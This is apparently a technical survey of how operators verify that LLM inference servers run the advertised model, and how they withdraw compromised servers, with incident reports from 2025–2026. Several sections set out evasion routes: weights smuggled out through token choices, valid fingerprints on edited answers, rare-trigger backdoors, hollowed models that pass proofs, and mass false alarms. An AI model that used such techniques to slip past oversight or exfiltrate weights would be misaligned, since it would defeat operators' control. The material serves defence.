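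Cankaya instead kept the ordinary routines and recorded the conditions. In tests with vLLM and another popular engine, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software, weights, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave identical results. The content of other users' requests did not affect the results. Results did vary with some routines for integer-quantised models, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

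Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the server mainly has to log the batch size at each step. If it processes new prompts and continuing answers together, it also has to log their lengths.

The checker doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. For attention, one of the two main parts of a layer, the program matched all 71 million values tested. For the other part, it reproduced every intermediate value from four types of NVIDIA GPU.

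Cankaya also estimated how many server processors it would take to check 3,200 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens per request, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three, and imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many.

Exact comparison has no tolerance that could mask a small alteration. But it requires an accurate log, and if an operator forgets to record a GPU library update, healthy servers could fail the comparison. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the largest models.

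### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods tolerate small differences and look for larger ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the list of several thousand numbers that a model produces just before it scores the possible next tokens. Rounding disturbs the small numbers in this list most, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. The server packs their positions and values into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares its numbers with those in the fingerprint.

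An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have the wrong exponent. It also fails if the remaining digits differ too much. The researchers tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters:

| Difference between server and checker | Wrong exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Different GPUs, or a different number of them | At most 20 |
| Different software for the attention calculation | At most 28 |
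| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, TOPLOC detected all of these changes and raised no false alarms. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit after analysing the same measurements, so results on new hardware could be worse. Smaller changes are also harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was narrow, and they expect TOPLOC to have difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning or minor edits to a prompt.

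Making the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the fingerprints in a training run that relied on computers the organisers didn't control. In that run, checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The computers' owners received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and couldn't predict which batches the organisers would check.

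A matching fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. An intruder could edit an answer, run the advertised model over the edited version and send a valid fingerprint. A provider could also have a cheaper model write the answers and use the advertised model only for the fingerprints.

### DiFR: checking each token against a shared seed

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of each token instead. vLLM picks a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed can recreate it.

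Suppose the model scores "cat" at 2.0 and "dog" at 1.8, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so a healthy server writes "dog". The checker might calculate the scores as 2.01 and 1.79 because of rounding, but "dog" still wins, by 2.39 to 2.11. If the server wrote "cat", the checker records a gap of 0.28. In general, the gap is

(ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ)

where ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the checker's choice and s the server's. The gap is zero when they agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens from healthy servers. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens, after capping extreme values.

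The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, changing one setting at a time. The table gives results for the largest model. The score counts only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of healthy batches. A score of 0.5 means the test did no better than guessing, and 1.0 means it perfectly separated healthy batches from the rest.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
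|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test detected heavily compressed weights from about two answers' worth of text, but never detected the small temperature change. One reason is that it had to accept several types of GPU as healthy. When the server and checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. An operator with uniform servers can therefore run a more sensitive test than an outsider who doesn't know the provider's hardware.

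The researchers also simulated a bug that made the server ignore the model's scores when choosing 1% of tokens, somewhat like the 2025 bug in Anthropic's token-choosing code. In one version, the server picked at random between the two most likely tokens. The average gap did not reveal this bug on the largest model, but a statistic based only on the most extreme gaps detected it within 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several statistics side by side, though each one adds its own false alarms.

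A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but sends 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and needs no shared seed. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model chose the text.

Checking takes less GPU time than generating because a GPU can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Reading is typically three to five times faster per token. The saving is smaller for long prompts, which both machines have to read. Cankaya cites an average of about 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer on one popular service. If writing a token takes four times as long as reading one, the original request takes 5,400 + 4 × 600 = 7,800 units of GPU time and the check takes 6,000. Checking 1% of requests would then add about 0.8% to the fleet's GPU time.

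These experiments mostly simulate wrong models and settings, not defective chips. A memory fault that changed "Helium" to "Oxygen", as in Yamamoto and Matsuura's test, would probably produce a large gap, but the checker would detect it only if it happened to sample that answer.

### A separate verification server

An intruder who controls a server could also use its answers to smuggle out the weights. Choosing between two plausible tokens can encode one bit, and a busy server sends out a great many tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose using Token-DiFR to limit this:

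1. The gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and software version.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and recalculates them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate large discrepancies, and can slow down or isolate the server responsible.

With a known seed, only about 2% of positions have more than one acceptable token. If each of those has two, an intruder can send an average of 0.02 bits per token without raising suspicion. A free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would carry 17 bits.

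That estimate is simplified. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues put the upper limit on the rate of theft at less than 0.5% of the unrestricted rate, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. In a large fleet, that hundredfold difference would greatly change the number of false alarms.

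The protection depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The verification server runs the correct code, and the intruder doesn't control it.
- The log contains every message that leaves the data centre, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which records the verification server will pick.
- The verification server doesn't itself provide a way to steal the weights.
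- The intruder can't choose the seeds.

The scheme also assumes that the weights can leave only through the answers. An intruder with another network connection could ignore it altogether.

The verification server can be slower and simpler than the servers it checks, which makes it easier to protect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it inside a TEE, keeping it offline most of the time, or using a copy of the code from before the break-in. But it holds another copy of the weights, so attackers have one more target.

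### How many altered answers a check would catch

Suppose a checker samples a fraction p of answers and recognises each altered answer it samples with probability q. If the server alters m answers, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pq)ᵐ

The table uses a sampling rate of 1%, with one alteration that is easy to recognise and one that is hard.

| Altered answers (m) | Easy to recognise (q = 0.9) | Hard to recognise (q = 0.1) |
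|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A fault that spoils every answer would soon spoil 500 answers, but an intruder who changed ten answers to one person would probably go undetected. The formula also assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently. If a test cannot detect a certain change, q is zero and more sampling does not help.

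To find individual bad servers, an operator also has to take enough samples from each one. If 0.1% of a fleet's answers are wrong, 3,200 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer, however large the fleet is. But a single bad server among 10,000 produces about 0.01% of the answers, so 3,200 random samples would include one of its answers only 27% of the time.

The time this takes depends on how many tokens the test needs. If a test needs N tokens and a server writes R tokens per second, collecting the sample takes

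N / (pR)

seconds. At 2,000 tokens per second and a 1% sampling rate, a test that needs 1,000 tokens has enough after 50 seconds, and one that needs 10,000 has enough after more than eight minutes. The checker can shorten the wait by sampling more, at greater cost.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 servers every hour, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging a healthy server. The number of healthy servers flagged each day is

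10,000 × 24 × 1/10,000 = 24

If one server a day is faulty and the check always finds it, only one alarm in 25 is genuine. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues use to compare methods, the fleet would produce 2,400 false alarms a day. False alarms could also use up any limit on how many servers the control software may eject automatically.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a second failure before withdrawing a server. If the two checks are independent, healthy servers fail both only 1 time in 100 million, or about once every 14 months across the fleet. However, the operator will miss more faults, since a check that finds 90% of bad servers finds 81% if they have to fail twice. A second check helps less when the cause of the false alarms is persistent. If the operator adds a new type of GPU without adjusting the limits, the same healthy servers could fail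 every time.

Small experiments can't establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If 20,000 independent checks produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700 at the usual 95% confidence limit, which would mean up to 36 false alarms a day in this fleet. Ong and colleagues' test of each GPU combination was about this size, with 400 prompts, 17 fingerprints per prompt and three models. Fingerprints from the same prompt aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

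### Tests open to customers

Customers usually can't see a server's internal numbers or its random choices. If the model's weights are public, they can still run their own copy and compare. Karvonen and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collects many answers from the service and from the known copy, then tests whether the two sets could come from the same model. It compares the answers position by position and needs nothing but text.
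- A rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the known copy for each prompt. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. The test couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original.
- LOGIC, a method from the company behind inference.net, collects the 20 highest log-probabilities (the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) at selected positions and compares them with a recalculation. The provider has to supply these numbers.

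Another simple measure is the average probability the known copy assigns to the service's text. A dishonest provider can defeat this measure. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit model and adjusted its temperature until the average matched the original's. Tests based on that average then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

Customers can use Token-DiFR at temperature zero without knowing the seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it to audit five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

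Those larger differences don't necessarily mean worse answers. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. A customer can detect a difference this way but may not be able to tell whether it comes from a harmless choice of template or a cheaper model. A dishonest provider could also run the proper model only for temperature-zero requests, which few ordinary users make.

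Developers of open models have also compared the companies that serve their models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, measured how often and in what way each vendor's version called outside tools. Some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version.

All these tests assess a service as a whole. Customers generally don't know which server answered them, so one faulty machine among hundreds would barely change the result. If the weights are secret, customers also have no reference copy to compare against. They can compare today's answers with last month's, but an ordinary update might explain any change. Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE addresses this by recalculating parts of the secret model inside a TEE.

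### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that it computed an answer correctly, without revealing the model's weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. For each answer, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a publicly stated model design, using weights that match the commitment, turns the prompt into that answer. These proofs need no trusted hardware.

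Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for routine use. Figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues imply that a system called zkLLM would need more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The newer zkGPT takes about 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026).

Proving only part of the calculation saves time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks. The server first committed to the values passed between chunks, then proved the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. If only one of the other 161 chunks was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. Catching the same fault with 95% probability would take 160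 independent audits.

The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, this version and the ordinary one ranked the same next token highest at only about 85% of positions. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that a GPU server ran the ordinary version correctly.

Gong and colleagues found a different gap, which affects models with secret weights. A provider can advertise a large model, fill most of it with weights that do nothing, and run only a small model inside it. In simplified form, part of each layer calculates

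output = x + f(x)W

where x is the input and W is a matrix of weights. If every number in W is zero, the output equals x. The layer counts towards the model's advertised size, but the provider can skip it. The proof is still valid, because the committed weights really do produce that answer.

The attack doesn't break the mathematics of the proof, which never guaranteed that the provider did a certain amount of work. It doesn't apply when the weights are public or the commitment matches a known model. An operator checking its own fleet knows the weights, so the attack mainly affects customers who pay for a large secret model.

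A TEE can check a GPU's work much faster than a cryptographic proof can. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, let an ordinary GPU do the heavy calculations while a protected processor checks them. Earlier systems of this type use Freivalds' algorithm, which tests a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random column of numbers r and checking that

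A(Br) = Cr

This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B again. Using random numbers also catches errors that would cancel in a plain sum. Suppose a row of C should be [19 22] and the GPU returns [20 21]. Both rows add up to 41, but with r = (1, 3), the correct row gives 85 and the wrong one gives 83.

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to the attention calculation and tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the first token arrived 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than when the protected processor did all the computation. The cryptographic system zkLLM was about 100 times slower than their design.

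### What correct answers can hide

A compromised server can answer every question correctly while copying the prompts to an outsider. It would pass checks by recalculation, customer audit and cryptographic proof, because its answers are right. To detect the copying, an operator has to check the server's code, watch its network traffic or set tripwires, such as planted credentials that raise an alarm when used.

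Sampling is also weak against a server that misbehaves only on rare inputs. Suppose an intruder's code alters the answer only when a request contains a secret phrase, which happens once per million requests, and the server handles a million requests a day. A checker that samples 1% of requests would see an altered answer about once every 100 days. The operator can shorten this delay by always checking certain requests, such as those that ask the model to run commands, but has to guess which ones an attacker would choose.

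Even checking every answer wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved weights, because the trusted copy has it too.

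## Fail-over studies: keeping the service running after a withdrawal

When a check flags a server, the operator has to stop sending it work and move that work to other servers. Operators already do this for crashed machines, and most published fail-over tests cover crashes. Unlike a crashed server, a compromised one may keep answering requests, so some of the usual steps are too slow or rely too much on the server itself.

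### Cordon, drain and cut-off

Kubernetes operators cordon a machine by marking it unschedulable, which stops Kubernetes from starting new pods there. They drain it by also ending the pods that are already running. In an inference fleet, a full withdrawal goes like this:

1. The operator's software cordons the machine.
2. The gateway stops sending it new requests.
3. The serving engine finishes its current requests within a grace period, or the gateway moves them elsewhere.
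4. Kubernetes ends the pods and starts a replacement on another machine.
5. The replacement loads the model and passes attestation.
6. The gateway adds the replacement to its pool.

Cordoning a compromised node does not by itself protect users' prompts. It keeps new pods off the node, but a serving engine already running there stays in the gateway's pool and continues to receive requests. At one request every three seconds, it would receive another 1,200 prompts in an hour.

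Draining has safeguards for routine maintenance. Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node* explains that an operator can set a disruption budget, the minimum number of copies of an application that must stay available. With three copies and a minimum of two, Kubernetes ends one copy and blocks any further drain until a replacement is healthy. Draining also leaves DaemonSet pods running. These helper programs run on every machine and may hold their own credentials.

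With a suspected compromise, the priorities are different:

| | Maintenance | Suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress | Let them finish | Cut them off and restart them elsewhere |
| Disruption budget | Respect it | Override it |
| Keys and certificates | Leave them valid | Revoke them at once |
| Network connection | Leave it on | Block it from outside the machine |
| Logs and memory | No need to keep them | Copy them before shutdown if possible |
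| Return to service | When the work is done | After repair and a fresh attestation |

Letting a server finish its current requests spares users a delay, but if the server is compromised, it also leaves their prompts within the attacker's reach and lets the attacker influence the rest of each answer. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl drain*, an operator can shorten the grace period and bypass disruption budgets. But Kubernetes relies on an agent on the server to stop the containers, and an attacker who controls the server could make the agent ignore the instruction. The operator therefore has to block the server's network connection at a switch or another device that the server doesn't control.

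### GPU quarantine with NVSentinel

NVIDIA's open-source tool NVSentinel can automatically withdraw servers with faulty GPUs. In *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS*, jingchaozhang tested it on two H100 servers and measured about 20 seconds between injecting a GPU fault and the server being cordoned. By default, NVSentinel only monitors, and operators have to turn on quarantine and draining separately.

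NVIDIA's *Node Drainer* describes three ways NVSentinel can end running pods: waiting for them to finish, evicting them immediately, or deleting them after a set time. The example configuration waits for pods to finish and sets the deletion timeout at 60 minutes. If a reset would fix a GPU, NVSentinel can end only the pods that use it. That makes sense for a defective GPU, but an intruder who controls the host can reach the other pods too.

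Readmission is also automatic. NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine* explains that a server returns to normal scheduling once all its health checks show that it has recovered. A compromised server with working hardware could meet that condition, so an operator who uses NVSentinel for integrity failures would need a separate rule that ends the quarantine only after a fresh attestation.

### Why a replacement takes minutes

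Starting a model server involves much more than copying the weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM on servers that had not run the model before. Startup took 57 seconds for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 85 seconds for one with 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds, including:

- 24.4 seconds to compile GPU code
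- 17.2 seconds to initialise the engine
- 12.6 seconds to work out how much memory to give the KV cache
- 7.5 seconds to start the first process
- 6.9 seconds to load the weights

*Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time grows in direct proportion to the size of the weights, so weights matter more in larger models. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports restarting the very large DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 156.5 seconds, or 91.9 seconds when the weights were already in GPU memory. Hashing the weights and passing attestation take extra time.

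Restarts in production are slower still. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 18 weeks of records from a cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 copies of various models. They counted 5,762 restarts, about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes.

Kim and colleagues cut startup time to 11–21 seconds by having the first server share its weights and compiled code with the others through a common memory pool. They tested two servers with an emulated pool. In a real fleet, a compromised first server could pass altered code to every later one, so each server would have to check what it reads against one approved copy. Separately compiled code might not match that copy even without an attacker. When two servers compiled the same model, their files differed in a few bytes that recorded timing measurements.

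When one copy of a large model is split across several GPUs, each step of the calculation needs all of them, so losing one stops the rest. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full restart of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, took 348 seconds after a single GPU process died.

### Experiments with failed servers

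Researchers have tried to shorten these outages by keeping spare engines ready, repairing the group without a full restart, or copying the KV cache to other machines. The table includes two further systems, described in *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Test system | Injected failure | Ordinary recovery | New method |
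|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | One server with 8 GPUs, four models | Killed every engine process | 80–157 s | 4.6–6.2 s |
| Sun and colleagues | Six servers with 8 GPUs each, DeepSeek-V3 | Killed one GPU process | 348 s | Two pauses, of 11 s and 8 s |
| Cao and colleagues | Eight GPUs, each with its own copy of Qwen3-14B | Stopped one copy | 83.3 s | 29.9 s |
| Qian and colleagues | 8 or 16 servers with one GPU each, Llama-3.1-8B | Failed one or two servers | Up to 10 minutes | 29–35 s |

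The times aren't directly comparable. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues measure until the engine is ready to serve, while Cao and colleagues measure until users' delays return to within 5% of normal. Qian and colleagues took the 10-minute figure from earlier work rather than measuring it on their own servers.

**A standby engine on the same GPUs.** Saereesitthipitak and colleagues use a separate process to hold the model's weights in GPU memory, so the weights survive if the serving engine crashes. A second engine waits on the same GPUs and shares those weights, using 4 to 8 gigabytes of extra memory per GPU. In one test, two copies of a model shared a load that was too heavy for one. An ordinary restart took 148 seconds, by which time the median wait for a first token had risen from 1.3 to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. With the standby engine, service resumed in 5.8 seconds and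 one request failed.

This method assumes the surviving weights are still correct. After a suspected compromise, the operator can't trust the weights or the standby engine, because the attacker may have controlled the machine that held both. The researchers' slower method for damaged GPUs, which took between 22 and 55 seconds, is a better guide because it restores a saved engine and loads the weights afresh. The saved engine would need its own approved hash, since restoring it skips the normal startup.

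**Repairing the group.** DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a GPU failure may make some of its "experts" unavailable. Sun and colleagues' system copies the missing experts from other GPUs or from backups in ordinary memory, continues at reduced capacity, and lets the repaired process rejoin later. Even with 16 failed processes, no pause exceeded 21 seconds. Requests in progress failed, and users had to resend them.

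The GPUs in this system detect a failure when another GPU doesn't respond within one second, but a compromised GPU server would respond on time. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude silent data corruption and machines that behave maliciously. The GPUs also write directly into each other's memory, so after a compromise the operator has reason to suspect the whole group.

**Copying the KV cache.** Cao and colleagues spread copies of each server's KV cache across the other servers, so interrupted requests can continue there. While the failed server reloads its main model, it runs a small model that helps a busy server generate text faster. The average wait for a first token during the disruption fell by about 30% with one of eight servers down, and by 83% with four down.

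Qian and colleagues also copy the KV cache, and they replace a failed server with its counterpart from another copy of the model. This reduced average response times by a factor of up to 3.1 after a failure and increased them by 2.3% to 4.0% in normal operation. They also report a 379-fold improvement in the average wait for a first token, but this figure is so large because requests kept piling up in the comparison system, so it depends heavily on the load they chose.

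All four studies injected crashes or machine losses, and none tested a server that kept running under an attacker's control. Their recovery times therefore leave out the time needed to detect a compromise, revoke keys and decide what to discard.

### Why suspect results should be recomputed

Moving a conversation's KV cache to another server avoids recomputing it, which helps most with long prompts. *GhostServe* (2026) shows that the cache can exceed 300 gigabytes for long inputs. But a cache copied from a compromised server can carry corruption to the new one.

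Ordinary safeguards don't detect a falsified cache. In Cao and colleagues' system, each block of stored cache has a label calculated from the text it represents. The label helps a server find the right block, but it doesn't depend on the cached numbers, so an attacker could store false numbers under a correct label. To check them, a healthy server would have to recompute the cache, which would make the stored copy unnecessary.

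Partial answers are risky too. Cao and colleagues' gateway keeps the text of every request in progress, including the tokens generated so far, and can replay it on another server so that the new server can continue the answer if the first one crashes. But if the first server was compromised, the generated text may include the attacker's words, and the new server would treat them as part of the conversation. It is safer to discard the unfinished answer and start again from the user's last message. Earlier answers are also suspect if the compromised server generated them after its last reliable integrity check.

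The suspect server may also have stored cache for other servers' requests. The operator should delete those copies, along with any shared cache the server contributed.

Recomputing is affordable if the work is spread out. One eight-GPU copy of a model in Saereesitthipitak and colleagues' tests could hold 55 conversations of 33,000 tokens each, and typically took about 1.3 seconds to start answering a prompt of that length. Rebuilding all 55 would take roughly

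55 × 1.3 ≈ 72 seconds

of one copy's time, or about 7 seconds each for ten copies.

With confidential serving, the gateway can't read the conversation and so can't replay it. The user's device has to encrypt the conversation again for a newly attested server.

### How much capacity a fleet can lose

If N servers run at an average load of u and the operator removes k of them, the load on the rest becomes

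uN / (N − k)

For 100 servers at 80% load, this gives:

| Servers removed | Load on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 114% |

The fleet can lose N(1 − u) servers, or 20 here, before demand exceeds capacity. If 30 are removed, the remaining 70 receive enough work for 80, and a queue builds up. When the 30 return, the fleet has 20 servers' worth of spare capacity to clear it. The queue from a four-minute shortage therefore takes two minutes to clear, or longer if users resend their requests.

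Delays become serious before a fleet is full, because requests arrive unevenly. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues with four copies of a model, losing one raised the average wait for a first token from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds. About 97% of the requests in the affected period had never run on the failed copy. In their eight-GPU test with ordinary recovery, losing one copy had little effect at 8 or 9 requests per second, but the average wait was 1.5 seconds at 10 requests per second and 26.7 seconds at 12.

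Running each copy of the model on a group of servers reduces the margin further. Suppose each copy spans two servers, so the 100 servers form 50 pairs. Withdrawing ten compromised servers from ten different pairs would take 20 servers out of service and use up all the spare capacity.

### Ejection limits and panic thresholds

Load balancers limit how many failing servers they remove so that the rest are not overloaded. Envoy, a widely used open-source load balancer, can temporarily eject a server that returns repeated errors. Rust Digger's *outlier detection.proto*, a copy of Envoy's settings file, gives the default limit as 10% of the servers, though Envoy will always eject at least one. The first ejection lasts 30 seconds, and later ones last longer. Envoy would not eject a compromised server through this mechanism if it answered normally, and would soon readmit any that it did eject.

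Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes a second safeguard. By default, if fewer than 50% of the servers are available, Envoy ignores the health checks and sends requests to all the servers or to none, depending on its settings.

Sending requests to every server is reasonable if the health checks may be wrong or if struggling servers can still answer some requests, but it conflicts with failing closed. Suppose 60 of 100 servers fail attestation and the operator reports them to Envoy as unhealthy. In panic mode, Envoy could spread requests evenly across all 100, sending 60% of them to servers that failed attestation.

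A backup group doesn't always prevent this. In one of Envoy's examples, 5% of the main group and 65% of the backup group are healthy. The main group goes into panic mode and still gets 7% of the traffic, and nearly all of that 7% would reach unhealthy servers.

Operators can set the threshold to 0%, which turns panic mode off. Envoy then uses only healthy servers and returns an error if there are none. Operators can also remove servers that fail attestation from Envoy's list, so that panic mode can't route requests to them. Revoking those servers' keys and certificates adds protection if the load balancer still sends them requests by mistake.

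NVSentinel also limits withdrawals. According to NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker*, it stops cordoning servers once it has cordoned 50% of a cluster's GPU servers within five minutes. It then neither cordons more servers nor returns recovered ones to service until a person investigates and resets it.

The default is too high for the fleet in the example, which runs out of capacity after losing 20 servers. NVIDIA also lets operators set a fixed number, such as 15. But both limits count only recent cordons. A fault that removed eight servers every five minutes would never reach 15 in one window, but it would remove 24 in a quarter of an hour. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the total number of servers out of service.

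### Mass withdrawal by accident or attack

A wrong reference value can make every updated server fail attestation at once, so Google halts a rollout when failures rise. NVIDIA similarly lists misconfigured health checks, temporary infrastructure problems and software bugs as reasons for its limit.

An attacker who controls the verifier can shut down the service by deliberately causing the same thing. On GPUs vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attacker might also trigger memory errors that lead to quarantine. An attacker could also make many healthy servers fail to trip the limit and prevent the automatic withdrawal of the few servers they control. The limit should therefore not apply to servers with confirmed signs of compromise, and staff need a way to cut those off by hand.

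Operators have several ways to handle a large number of failures, and each has a cost.

Removing servers in stages keeps enough of them running to handle the load. If 40 of the 100 servers fail attestation, the operator can repair 20 while the other 20 keep working, then return the repaired servers to service and repair the others. Users of the second 20 remain exposed in the meantime, so the operator should first remove the servers with the strongest evidence of compromise and send only non-confidential requests to the failed servers still in use.

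Confirming a result independently, with a second verifier or by recalculating some answers, reduces false alarms. But two verifiers that use the same wrong reference value will produce the same error.

Reserve capacity lets an operator remove compromised servers immediately. A service that needs 80 servers must have 110 to keep running after losing 30. Qian and colleagues object that idle spares waste expensive GPUs. Spares with the same software and chips as the main fleet may also fail for the same reason, so a reserve with an older approved software version or different hardware is more useful.

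A smaller fallback model stretches the remaining servers. Suppose 70 servers are left, demand would fill 80, and the fallback needs a quarter of the computing power per request. If a fraction x of requests goes to the fallback, then

80(1 − x) + 20x = 70

so x is one sixth. Those users get answers that may be worse, and the fallback needs reference values of its own.

The last option is to refuse some requests. With 70 servers and demand for 80, the operator has to turn away one request in eight to stop the queue from growing. The owner of an application that handles medical records may prefer an error message to an answer from a server that failed attestation, while the owner of a public chatbot running published weights may accept more risk. The operator has to set rules for these cases before an incident, because at 114% load the queue grows while the operator decides.

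## Incident reports: compromised and misconfigured servers, 2025–2026

Fail-over experiments mostly simulate servers that crash. In the incidents that AI companies reported between September 2025 and November 2026, the servers generally kept responding to requests but gave poor answers, ran an attacker's code or let outsiders copy users' text. Most of the reports identify who noticed the problem and describe how staff dealt with it, in enough detail to judge whether attestation could have helped.

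### Anthropic: faulty settings that Anthropic had deployed itself

The faults in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem involved no attacker. The largest fault misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests to long-prompt servers. It affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and peaked at 16% on 31 August, two days after a load-balancing change.

Some users had much more trouble than average because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

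Attestation would probably have passed every server. Users noticed the problem first, and Anthropic gave several reasons why its own evaluations had missed it:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault that spoils a few tokens may not change the final answer to a test question.
- The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic had relied on them too heavily.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults.
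- The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

An evaluation can easily miss a fault this rare. Suppose a healthy model gets 80% of the questions right on a 1,000-question test, and 0.8% of the questions, or eight, go to the wrong servers. Even if the model gets all eight wrong, its score falls by less than one percentage point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points.

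Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying the correction on all platforms two weeks later. Automatically withdrawing the long-prompt servers would have been the wrong remedy, because only the routing was wrong. Anthropic had rolled back the faulty settings on its TPU servers on 2 September.

### NEAR AI: an attacker inside the protected environment

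NEAR AI runs models in confidential virtual machines and publishes its code and settings, so that customers can compare them with the attestation evidence. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code inside one of these machines. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two weaknesses that made this possible:

- The machine served its model with SGLang, an open-source serving engine. SGLang has an administrative route for updating weights, which can turn the data it receives into running code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect this route, but NEAR AI's settings never included one.
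- NEAR AI's own proxy, which decrypts requests and passes them to the engine, had a bug that let an outside request reach the administrative routes.

NEAR AI had deployed both programs itself, so comparing hashes would have found nothing wrong. The attestation evidence described the server correctly, and if the measurements covered the settings, it also showed that no password was set. The Block reports that NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but doesn't protect against a vulnerability in the software inside.

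Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November. NEAR AI found that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, while the server processed them. It found no sign that the attacker had read stored private conversations or uploaded files. The Block doesn't say who first noticed the attack.

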